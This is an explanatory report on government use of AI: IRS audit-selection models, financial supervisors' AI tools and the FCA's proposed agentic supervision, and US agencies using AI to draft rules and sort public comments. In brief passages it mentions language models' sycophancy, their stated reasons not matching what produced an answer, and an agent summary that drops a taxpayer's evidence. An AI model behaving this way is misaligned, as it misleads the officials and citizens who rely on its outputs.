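In May 2025, TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for not knowing whether its new models worked better than the old methods. The IRS had tested the models before deployment, in pilots or against past audit results, but had no adequate process for checking them once they were in use. It had no specific record of how the audits turned out for the corporate model. By then, contractors had received contracts worth more than $16 million to help build the models TIGTA examined.

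TIGTA also objected that these models do not routinely learn from audits. They use unsupervised learning, so they look for unusual returns without examples of right and wrong ones. This method can pick up a new tax dodge before any auditor has seen it, and it doesn't copy past auditors' preferences. But an unusual return is not always wrong, since a firm may simply have had a one-off loss. The models can also miss a careful cheat who makes every line look ordinary.

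The IRS left the audit results out because few of the audits had finished by February 2023, when it last ran the model that picks issues in individual returns for 2021. TIGTA replied that old results could still improve the next year's model. The model could stop suggesting issues where examiners keep finding nothing and start looking for issues that examiners added themselves and where they keep finding errors.

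In *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), TIGTA had already urged the IRS to use examination results to improve DIF, and the IRS had replied that those results contained nothing it could act on. This time the IRS agreed to all three recommendations, two of them subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. According to TIGTA, the recommendations were still open in January 2026.

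One of these models then produced poor first results. A partnership pays no tax but passes its profits and losses to its partners, which may be people, companies or other partnerships. Large partnerships had become much more common, and the IRS was auditing fewer than one in a thousand of them. It built a model to help find the riskiest ones. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) followed the model's use from selection to outcome.

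The model analysed 282,884 partnership returns for 2021 and identified 1,617 of the largest for consideration. The IRS picked 150 of those across different industries, chose 78 of the 150 for audit and added four related returns, for a total of 82. By the end of December 2025 it had closed 36 cases, 33 of them (92%) with no change.

The final rate should be lower because audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner. But even if the remaining 46 cases all lead to changes, 40% of the 82 audits will have ended without one. Among all partnership audits for 2021, 47% ended with no change, though those figures were also incomplete. The model also shouldn't get all the blame, since tax experts chose the risk factors and employees made the final selection. An auditor who can't trace money through many layers of partnerships may find nothing even when something is wrong.

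A few successes might still justify the programme. One study that TIGTA cites, in which the IRS took part, found that audits of complex partnerships bring in $20 for every dollar spent. The results so far do not show that the AI model has helped achieve such returns.

A simpler check of partnerships was better at finding suspects. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets had a discrepancy that takes only arithmetic to detect. It rejected the explanations of 182 and got no answer from another 163. The letters led to no audits of these 345. Reviewing the answers had used up much of the three years the law generally allows for an audit, and the division needed its staff for other work, including the AI-assisted programme.

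The IRS also ran the partnership model only once that year, so the programme never considered 2,204 returns that arrived later. The agency agreed to run the model several times a year.

### GAO's count of AI uses

GAO's audit, published in March 2026, looked at how the IRS manages AI, not at how well each model picks returns. Over almost two years, GAO compared the agency's internal lists of AI uses from 2022 to 2025, tested them for gaps and inconsistent dates without verifying every entry, and interviewed the officials responsible. It then checked its findings against federal rules and good practice.

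The tax authority's internal list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. That growth overstates the spread of AI, because 43 of the uses added in 2023 or later had begun before August 2022. Of the 126 uses, 43 were for tax compliance and detecting fraud, and 18 of those were in operation.

The public could not see much of this. The IRS had marked 65 uses as sensitive, as research exempt from publication, or both. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing what triggers an audit would help people avoid one. But of the 61 IRS uses that GAO had found publishable in June 2025, only 25 appeared as individual entries in the Treasury's public list, because officials had held some back. GAO published details of 57 itself in a supplement. FedScoop also counted 61 IRS uses in the Treasury's list in January 2026, but the matching total doesn't mean they were the same uses.

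The IRS's criminal investigators had several AI tools, bought from contractors, that gather information online to help build criminal cases, but even the internal list included none of them. Officials said the federal instructions had been unclear about commercial tools, and that they might also have kept some off the list to protect investigations. They planned to add seven uses. The omission matters because a federal memo requires extra checks for high-impact AI, and officials cannot apply them to systems they don't know about.

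Other entries were hard to use. More than a quarter did not state the benefit the IRS expected. One covered three uses of a model that the agency had built to choose returns for research audits. Two other units had since started using it to pick returns they suspected of being wrong, which affects different taxpayers and carries different risks. GAO thought these uses should be separate entries, but IRS officials disagreed. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* describes gaps that GAO had already found in the records of models that choose research audits.

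The people who could have fixed these problems were leaving. The research unit lost 63 AI workers, about a tenth of its staff, and the team that oversees AI governance lost over three quarters of its people. The IRS stopped its quality checks of the list in early 2025. In March it suspended central reviews of AI systems, citing changes in federal rules.

GAO made eight recommendations, and the IRS accepted all of them. They cover staff skills, the accuracy of the list, the search for AI in existing contracts, duplicated projects and ways to measure whether AI helps the agency meet its goals.

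### Fewer audits, less to learn from

TIGTA (2025) reported that Treasury leaders expect AI to help make up for job cuts at the IRS. But officials who build the models told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the IRS does fewer audits, so it has fewer outcomes from which to train new models or update old ones. It needs fresh outcomes most after a change in tax law, when people change their behaviour and old patterns become less useful. With poorer models, the remaining auditors would spend more of their time on returns with nothing wrong.

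The IRS opened 205,000 audits in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 335,000 a year earlier and more than a million as recently as 2017, according to Money (2026). It has also lost nearly a third of its audit staff. Heckman's *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (2026) reported that total headcount was still consistent with historical levels, but that the cuts came fast and took many experienced employees. Experience matters for the data as well as the audits, because when a new auditor misses an error, the return would be recorded as correct. A model trained on those records would learn not to select similar returns for audit.

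The damage will probably be greater for large partnerships than for ordinary returns. Even 205,000 new audits a year are plenty for a statistical model of common errors on ordinary returns, but the programme had closed only 36 large-partnership cases after two years, too few to learn much from.

Unsupervised models avoid part of the problem because they can produce scores without past outcomes. But the IRS still needs audits to check whether the scores are any good. In May 2025 an official in the research unit said that the team could not validate one new system because there were too few staff to collect the audit data. Another said that the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising audits because the programme might have nobody left to carry them out.

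Random audits show what a model missed, but an agency may be tempted to cut them because a random return is less likely to be wrong than one it already suspects. By early 2025, the IRS had begun a narrower version of this check on its partnership model, reviewing a sample of the returns the model had rated as having no risk.

### After GAO's audit

The IRS updated its AI policy in February 2026, while GAO was finishing its report. The policy brought back independent review of high-impact systems, but only for certain requirements. The policy's definition of high-impact AI, as quoted by Money, includes "AI that informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit". Under the policy, the same official must promote the use of AI and oversee compliance with the rules on its risks.

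In April 2026 GAO still listed all eight recommendations as open and expected a progress letter from the IRS in the autumn. By late September the inspector general had found that the IRS was inconsistent in tracking data-quality checks for high-impact models, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). The agency now had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). The IRS had therefore kept adding AI uses before completing the checks that GAO asked for.

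The IRS has also been looking for better ways to choose cases. It paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for this, according to Money. According to one project document, the IRS had 700 existing selection methods spread over more than 100 systems. It is unclear whether the IRS will continue with Palantir.

A more recent pilot goes beyond choosing returns. In November 2026 Jim Clifford, an IRS official who works on fraudulent returns, told a conference about an agentic tool for the later stages of possible fraud cases. The tool would organise letters to and from the taxpayer, summarise the taxpayer's reply and assemble a case for an employee to decide. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), by the researcher Kerry Thornhill, describes the talk based on a press report.

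Thornhill imagines a woman whose refund the IRS is holding while it checks her identity. She sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer, and the tool summarises them as "address documents provided". An employee with a long queue reads the summary and keeps the hold. She can't know whether the employee saw her employer's letter. The IRS could avoid this by giving employees the original pages and time to read them, but the press report did not establish whether it will.

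Clifford also cited 99% accuracy without clearly explaining what the figure measured. If it was the share of all returns classified correctly, it would mean little, because a system that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate if one return in a hundred were fraudulent.

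## Financial supervisors and the plan for AI agents that supervise firms

Large banks deal with their supervisor all year, whereas most taxpayers hear from the IRS only if something looks wrong with a return. A prudential supervisor, such as the banking arm of the European Central Bank (ECB), checks whether a bank could survive heavy losses. A conduct supervisor, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), checks how firms treat their customers and whether anyone is abusing the markets. Supervisors already use AI to read what firms send them. In July 2026, a review for the FCA proposed going further, with AI agents that would monitor firms continuously, prepare the FCA's next steps and exchange information with the firms' own agents.

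### A supervisor's year

*High expectation but low integration?* (Chiu and Prenio, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements, describes supervision as a cycle. A team plans which firms and risks to examine with the staff it has. It analyses each firm's figures, checks that the firm follows the rules and compares it with similar firms. It then discusses its findings with the firm, agrees on what must change and follows up. Finally, it reports to senior officials and uses what it has learned in the next plan.

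Technology that supervisors use for this work is called suptech. One long-standing kind uses machine learning to find outliers in returns, the tables of figures that firms file regularly. For example, a supervisor will want to know why one bank's bad loans fell while its rivals' doubled.

Supervisors have a lot of text that generative AI can process, including board minutes, audit reports, applications, inspection notes and years of letters. Prenio (2025) found in *Starting with the basics* that the tools in use mostly drafted letters and inspection reports, or summarised and translated documents. Many supervisors used public products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek. Tools that search an authority's rules and past decisions, or check whether a firm's document complies, were mostly in development or on trial.

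### Five systems and who checks them

The ECB's main system, IMAS, supports more than 70% of its supervisory processes. When a bank wants to appoint a director, for example, it files the documents through a web portal, IMAS routes the tasks and records each step, and supervisors assess whether the candidate is fit for the job. The portal, routing and record-keeping are conventional software. In February 2026 the ECB launched a first version of the SSM Cockpit, which puts AI assistants and analytical tools on the same screen as IMAS. The ECB plans to use AI to search files, help draft documents and warn of risks earlier. Chiu and Prenio report that banks and supervisors have exchanged more than 50,000 messages through IMAS, but they don't report how accurate the AI assistants are.

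AI has a larger role in a tool that Prenio describes, which an unnamed authority uses to oversee payment companies. Each year these companies submit reports from outside auditors on whether they follow the rules. The reports are long and arrive as scans, slides or tables. Software converts them to text, then a language model summarises them by topic and rates how well each company complies. Supervisors see the ratings on a dashboard, which helps them pick companies to examine or penalise.

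As with other risk scores, the hardest mistakes to find are good ratings given to offenders. For example, the scanning software might drop a footnote in which the auditor says that the company mixed customers' money with its own. The company would then get a good rating, and nobody would have a reason to open its report. Prenio does not mention random checks of reports from well-rated companies.

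Another authority is developing a tool for recovery plans, in which important banks explain how they would restore their finances after severe losses. The tool looks for each element that a plan must contain, classifies what it finds, gives reasons and marks points that need a closer look. Supervisors receive the results in a spreadsheet and make the final evaluation. They can check the tool fairly well because they can compare its results with a standard template.

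There is no such template for a project that analyses board minutes, partly to estimate how much each director dominates the discussion. The bank writes these summaries itself, so the tool may measure the minute-taker's style, and a bank that knew about the tool could edit its minutes to influence the results.

The system with the most freedom is an AI agent that one authority uses for regulatory applications. It checks that an application has the required content and looks up data on the applicant to test other requirements. It then starts or endorses the next step, which may be to return the application, pass it to a supervisor or approve it. Chiu and Prenio do not say what the applications are for, or whether an official confirms the approvals. Confirmation matters because applicants won't complain about an approval they should not have received, although they will complain if the agent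 wrongly returns their application.

### Why the surveys disagree

*Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) describes a survey by the trade publication Central Banking, which 35 institutions answered. Nine said they did not use AI in supervision, so 74% did, compared with 24% in the previous year's survey. Summarising was the most common use.

The FSI asked narrower questions of 42 authorities between January and March 2025, and its answers shrink quickly as the definition gets stricter:

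| What the survey counted | Authorities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI in supervision, 2026 (Central Banking) | 26 of 35 | 74% |
| Testing, developing or using generative AI, early 2025 (Prenio) | 32 of 42 | 76% |
| Already using generative AI, early 2025 (Prenio) | 12 of 42 | 29% |
| Having a generative AI tool that staff need to complete a process, early 2025 (Prenio) | 1 of 42 | 2% |

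An authority counts as a user in the first row even if only a few of its staff use a chatbot to summarise documents. Few tools were widely deployed, meaning part of most supervisors' normal work. Most of the 12 authorities in the third row let supervisors choose whether to use the tools. Even before generative AI spread, Prenio's *Peering through the hype* (2024) found that authorities had put more and more suptech tools into service, but that it was unclear how much these tools mattered to supervision.

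Adoption has probably grown since early 2025, though perhaps less than Central Banking's figures suggest. Chiu and Prenio surveyed 43 authorities between February and April 2026. Almost half of the 23 with at least partly connected computer systems used generative AI, as did a fifth of the other 20. That is about 15 authorities in total, or roughly a third. The FSI surveys members of a network for people interested in suptech, so the share among all supervisors may be lower.

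In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Rathi (2026) cited studies suggesting that more than 80% of financial firms were adopting AI. That is only slightly above the 74% of supervisors in Central Banking's survey, and both figures include light use.

The gap between firms and supervisors looks much wider for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Chiu and Prenio describe only one agent in use among supervisors, but they don't give a count, so there may be others. The 93% figure is also hard to interpret, because an agent with "autonomy" might sort emails or move money. The review for the FCA found that most firms still kept people in the loop.

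### Scattered records

An AI assistant can search only the records it can reach. Suppose an inspector's notes on a bank's weak cyber security are on a laptop, the bank's reply is in a colleague's inbox, and a report of a later break-in is in a database. An assistant connected only to the database would describe the break-in correctly but miss that the bank had been warned. Agents have a further problem because they also need to act in these systems, for example by opening a case or sending back a form.

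Only eight of the 43 authorities that Chiu and Prenio surveyed had fully connected their systems for collecting data, assessing risk, monitoring compliance and managing work. Another 15 had connected some of them. More than 40% named old technology, systems that can't exchange data, and poor data quality among their main difficulties. Connecting systems also makes it easier for an intruder who gets into one to reach the rest.

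In interviews, officials talked more about people and vendors. Supervisors are professionally sceptical and averse to risk, which makes them good at their job but slow to adopt new tools, especially if they think a vendor who knows little about supervision designed the change. Vendors often build their own models into what they sell, so an authority may find it hard to switch. Many authorities also seem to be choosing the same vendor. Supervisors regularly warn banks about this kind of dependence, and Chiu and Prenio suggest that they follow their own guidance. Authorities could also develop software together, since they do not compete. Brazil's central bank avoided some of this dependence by building its system in-house, and is now testing generative AI on top of it.

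Authorities with connected systems use more AI, but this doesn't show that every authority should connect all its systems. Those with connected systems are also more often in rich countries and more likely to have a strategy for data and technology, so the connection may not be the cause. About two thirds of the authorities without connected systems said their separate tools met their needs, which may well be true for a small authority with few banks to supervise.

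Hong Kong's connected system keeps a single profile for each bank, with its returns, incidents, documents and correspondence. More than 90% of the intended users work with it several times a week. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is now adding generative AI to help supervisors pull together the written evidence behind a bank's rating. Chiu works for the authority, so this assessment is not independent.

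### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, draws on 140 written submissions and makes seven recommendations, which the board is free to reject. The sixth is that the FCA should build an "Agentic Supervisory Model".

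Mills describes five roles a person can have when delegating work to AI. An *operator* uses AI as a tool, a *collaborator* plans and acts with it, and a *consultant* gets its recommendation and then decides. An *approver* authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an *observer* lets AI act within agreed limits and watches the results. Mills argues that most of the FCA's rules for firms still work well in the first three roles but less well in the last two. For the FCA's own AI, the review recommends going no further than the approver role.

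**Data from firms.** Firms now mostly send reports at fixed intervals and answer supervisors' questions. Mills wants them to send structured data more continuously, including some when particular events occur. The FCA would combine complaints, prices and evidence of customer outcomes from many firms. It would also analyse market transactions and orders for signs of abuse, scan advertisements for misleading claims, and map which firms depend on the same AI models, data providers and infrastructure.

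The simplest agents would search, summarise, draft and check. More advanced agents would watch risk indicators, link evidence within and between firms, and suggest further questions. The most advanced would sort what firms submit, test it against the FCA's expectations, keep a log of problems, and prepare requests for information or other actions for a supervisor to approve.

**Contact between agents.** Mills expects some supervisory agents to deal directly with firms' agents. The review contains no example, but an FCA agent might detect that complaints about rejected claims at one insurer have risen by half in a month. It requests the claims decisions from the insurer's agent, which sends them. The FCA agent compares them with the rules, finds that the insurer has been rejecting claims for a reason its policy does not allow, and drafts a letter. A supervisor then reads the evidence and decides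 whether to send the letter. Today people would do all these steps, which could take weeks.

In this example, the FCA's agent can only test the data that the insurer's agent sends. Mills calls for a way to establish each agent's identity and permissions, along with audit trails and rules for when to involve a person. These measures would show who sent the data but not whether the data were complete, so inspectors would still need to check some of the answers against the firm's records.

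Human supervisors would remain responsible for key decisions, including whether to intervene in a firm or take enforcement action. They would also oversee the AI and deal with firms, except where agents communicate with each other. That exception could become large if agents took over most routine contact.

**Safeguards.** The FCA's AI would have to meet the standards the FCA sets for firms. For example, people would have to be able to explain, audit and oversee it. Mills also recommends training staff, updating the rules on who is accountable, and introducing the model in phases, starting with the biggest risks. Small firms might get simpler connections and more time. The FCA would also need to decide how serious a problem must be before it acts, because firms might become afraid to try anything new if it reacted to everything the agents detected.

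The main safeguard is still the supervisor who approves what an agent has prepared, but automation bias could weaken it, especially if agents produce many requests a day. The recommendation does not set an acceptable error rate, require the FCA to test the agents on past cases first, or name an outside body to check them. The FCA can check whether a firm that uses AI meets these standards, but the review does not say who would check the FCA's own use of AI.

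### Is the model a necessity?

In the foreword, Mills calls the model "a necessity". One argument for it is that AI would let the FCA process applications faster and handle more cases. Another is that a regulator has to keep up with firms and criminals who use AI. The most specific argument is about harm that nobody can see by looking at one firm at a time.

Suppose 40 lenders use the same AI model to assess loan applications. Each gets 2,000 applications a month and normally refuses 20% of them, or 400. An update to the model then makes it wrongly refuse an extra 1% of applicants. Each lender now refuses about 420 people. Since the number would typically vary by about 18 from month to month by chance alone, no lender has much reason to investigate. Across all 40 lenders, though, refusals rise from 16,000 to 16,800, while chance would typically move the total by only about 113. A supervisor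 with all the figures would see at once that something had changed. (It would still have to rule out other causes, such as a recession, that affect every lender.)

This is a good argument for collecting comparable data from many firms quickly, but a weaker one for agents, because ordinary statistics can find the 800 extra refusals once the data are in one place. Agents would help more with the follow-up, such as asking 40 lenders which model they use and when it last changed. A small team could do that by hand for one problem but not for dozens at once. The amount of data also matters. Rathi says that the FCA has a billion rows of data a day, far too many for people to read, though existing software can already process much of that.

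The data may also not be good enough, and Mills acknowledges that weak data would undermine supervision. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, called data quality "the single most significant barrier to scaling AI in financial services" in an April 2026 report that the review cites. If lenders define a refusal differently from one another, the total in the example would mean little. Complaint figures can also mislead. For instance, if AI makes complaints easier to write, their number could rise without any change in how firms behave.

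Mills leaves open whether firms must make all their data machine-readable before agents can communicate widely, or whether the FCA should allow communication case by case. The review recommends a detailed study of this question before the FCA goes ahead, so Mills has not yet established that the full model is feasible.

Another objection is that the FCA's agents could miss the same problems as the firms they supervise. Firms told the review that they depend on a small group of mainly American models. If the FCA built its agents on the same models, an error in one could affect both a firm's decision and the FCA's check of it. Mills's fourth recommendation might reduce this risk. It proposes that the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms test AI, develop the ability to assess models itself, so that the FCA need not rely on what firms and developers say about them. But Mills is referring to the models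 that firms use, and does not propose that the lab also test the FCA's agents.

The industry's first reactions were mostly favourable. Sanders (2026), in *‘An essential guiding light for firms’*, reported that experts broadly welcomed the recommendations, though some warned that regulators and firms needed to be aligned. John Allan of the Investment Association, which represents fund managers, called the development of AI tools for supervision "especially important", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Larger firms have some reason to be pleased because, according to the review, they will probably be able to connect their agents sooner than small firms.

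### What the FCA has done since

The FCA already planned to use AI in its own work. In its plans for 2026/27, it said it was building an AI tool to speed up authorisations (its decisions on which firms may do business) and would use generative AI in supervision. It also planned to test automated data-sharing in a sandbox, a controlled setting for trials, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*. Two weeks before the review came out, Rathi said the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with each other.

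On publication day, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said the recommendations built on work already under way, including the FCA's own use of AI (International Adviser, *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*). At the launch event, the FCA indicated that it expected to move towards the agentic model (Deloitte, *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*).

The FCA went further on 19 October, when it said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" that would automate more supervision and intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Three days later, a draft speech by Rathi was more cautious, describing how agents could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence while specialists kept making the difficult judgements (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026)). The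 FCA was also recruiting for two senior AI jobs, which attracted hundreds of applicants, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026).

On 24 November the FCA set out, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or use AI agents. Technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, help make payments or take investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

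## US agencies that use AI to draft rules and read public comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires US federal agencies to seek public comment and explain their decisions in writing when they issue, change or repeal a rule. Several agencies now use AI to sort the comments. Officials have also planned to use AI to draft new rules and pick old ones to repeal.

### How an agency makes a rule

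A US agency first publishes a proposed rule with its reasons. Anyone can then send comments, and a controversial proposal may attract millions. The agency must consider them and answer the significant ones, such as one that points out a mistake in its cost estimate. It then publishes the final rule with a preamble that sets out its evidence, reasoning and answers to comments. People or companies can challenge the rule in court, and judges must strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that courts are supposed to defer to agencies but often go through a rule line by line looking for errors.

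AI can help agencies at every step of rulemaking before a rule is challenged in court. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs has used AI to repeal guidance documents, which usually don't require public comment. Democracy Forward, a critic of the Trump administration, obtained department records that confirm this and describes them in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*.

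### The plan to draft transport rules with Gemini

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could write a rule. The news organisation ProPublica, which interviewed six of the department's staff, reported the plan the following month. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Writing a complex rule can now take years. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said "We want good enough," and told a meeting in January that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a proposal should be ready for White House review within 30 days.

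In the demonstration, the presenter typed in keywords for a topic the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text for the Code of Federal Regulations, the legally binding part. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". But courts look for an agency's reasons in the preamble, so the agency could lose in court if its preamble only sounds right.

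Staff worried about mistakes in rules that keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. The department had fewer people to catch those mistakes because it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared Gemini to "a high school intern".

An employee said the department had already used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January. ProPublica did not name the rule, so outsiders can't tell whether it has since been published or how much of the draft survived. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully able to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one thought the claim was mostly marketing. The department's published AI plans showed a more modest use by August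 2026. It has agentic AI that categorises comments and detects their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026).

### DOGE, SweetREX and the search for rules to repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk, proposed in a July 2025 presentation to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026, and promised to save 93% of the working hours. The plan gave a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. When they wrote in February 2026, the deadline had passed and the promised mass repeal had not happened. DOGE had also officially disbanded, as Aida notes in *Ticking the Boxes*.

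DOGE associates at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also developed a tool called SweetREX, named after one of them, Christopher Sweet. They planned to offer it to other agencies, and staff from the EPA and the State Department joined a call about it in August 2025, according to beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. The tool was intended to choose regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, according to Skerry in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*. Each agency would decide how much human oversight to add.

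FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* (May 2026) describes documents HUD released about SweetREX, an AI tool that would go through all of HUD's regulations and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each one. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decision.

The process favoured deletion. Instructions told staff to treat elimination as "the default case" and to write down their reasons if they disagreed, so a busy employee could accept a deletion without writing anything. The goal was to remove provisions that "may represent potential overreach" or impose unnecessary burdens, which could describe almost any rule. Language models also tend to give users the answer they seem to want (known as sycophancy), so a model with these instructions would probably recommend many deletions.

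DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. The 36-hour figure is hard to believe, because it works out to about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly.

HUD has not said whether it deployed SweetREX, and its public list of AI uses omits the tool. In a document from May or June 2025, HUD staff were told that they had received a spreadsheet of provisions that "the system" had marked for elimination. Democracy Forward infers that the system used AI, because HUD produced the document in response to a request for AI records. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they don't show whether HUD has repealed or written any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations.

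### Sorting the comments

Agencies' use of AI to read comments is better documented than their use of it to draft rules. Lee reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative AI tool that classifies commenters as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposed rule. The EPA has announced plans to use AI to sort comments into categories and says people will still supervise the whole process.

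The CDC's labels could mislead someone who relied on them alone. An agency has to answer the arguments in comments, and it generally shouldn't decide by counting the people on each side. For example, a laboratory might write that it supports a rule but can't meet the 24-hour reporting deadline because its test takes two days. The label "supports" would be correct, but it would leave out the problem with the deadline, which is the only part of the comment the agency needs to answer.

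Even before AI, agencies did not read every comment closely. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Coglianese said software now does this quickly and rather effectively. Agencies also have older software that groups comments with similar wording, so that staff needn't read thousands of copies of the same form letter. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, warns that generative AI could defeat this software by expressing one idea in thousands of different ways. A language model may be better at recognising that such comments make the same point.

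AI could also help staff find the rare comments that raise points an agency must answer. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 comments, including 100 of this kind, and a model picks out 1,000 for staff to read, including 95 of those 100. By reading the 1,000 carefully, staff may well miss fewer important points than if they had skimmed all 50,000.

They would still need some way to find the other five. If they checked 1,000 of the remaining 49,000 comments at random, they would have about a one in ten chance of seeing any of them. In *Some First Principles*, Ascher suggests running the model on comments from past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. Another option is to check whether the model's summary of new comments covers a sample that staff have independently judged significant. Ascher argues that if an agency can check the model only by redoing all the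 work, it may be better not to use the model.

### The emails to California's air regulators

Comments can also mislead an agency about who sent them. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

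The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired it for the campaign. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, and he did not answer questions about who paid.

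Several emails that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, and one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. District staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments and got five replies. Two said they had sent letters, and three said they knew nothing about them.

The district rightly decided that it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch from five answers. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing about their letters could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. People who reply to such an enquiry also probably differ from those who ignore it.

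Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Clevinger had earlier described contacting more than half a million people from the company's database. About 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 emails, which is plausible without AI. But that response rate does not explain why three people had never heard of letters in their names. Several accounts call the emails AI-generated, including *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, but nobody has established that they were.

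The emails may not have decided the vote either. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced it, but Klink said that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

The board sent the proposals back to a committee without setting a date for their return. Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, but neither had opened a formal investigation by March 2026. Nastri said the district was considering a more aggressive check of the comments and a secure portal for future ones. At the time of the Brookings essay, the main federal comment website already had a test to keep out bots and limited each organisation to 500 automated submissions an hour. At that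 rate, an organisation would need 40 hours to submit 20,000 comments. Such limits slow a campaign but don't check whether the people named in it agreed to take part.

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area over a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Bay Area Council, a business and civic group, paid a software company that uses AI and that sent regulators at least 85 letters. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Chevron, an oil company and council member, gave the council about $150,000 that quarter, and the council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

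### Can a rule drafted with AI be reasoned?

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't specify who must write the first draft of a rule, and agencies have sometimes used contractors. One could argue that a court should judge only the published reasons, not who or what drafted them. Ascher and Lewis reply that the law requires officials to think a problem through, and that an official who approves a model's draft after 12 minutes has not done this, even if the draft is persuasive. They also note that courts already make agencies explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules. By the same logic, an agency would have to explain why it chose a language model, what prompts it used and how it checked the output.

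The reasons a model gives for its answer may not be what produced it. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that courts have this problem with people too, since an official can give a lawful reason for a decision made on other grounds. Courts work around this by checking that the agency followed proper procedures. The article argues that this solution suits AI less well because agencies have to rely on people but can choose not to rely on AI. Officials also take an oath, and civil service and whistleblower protections make it safer for them to speak candidly.

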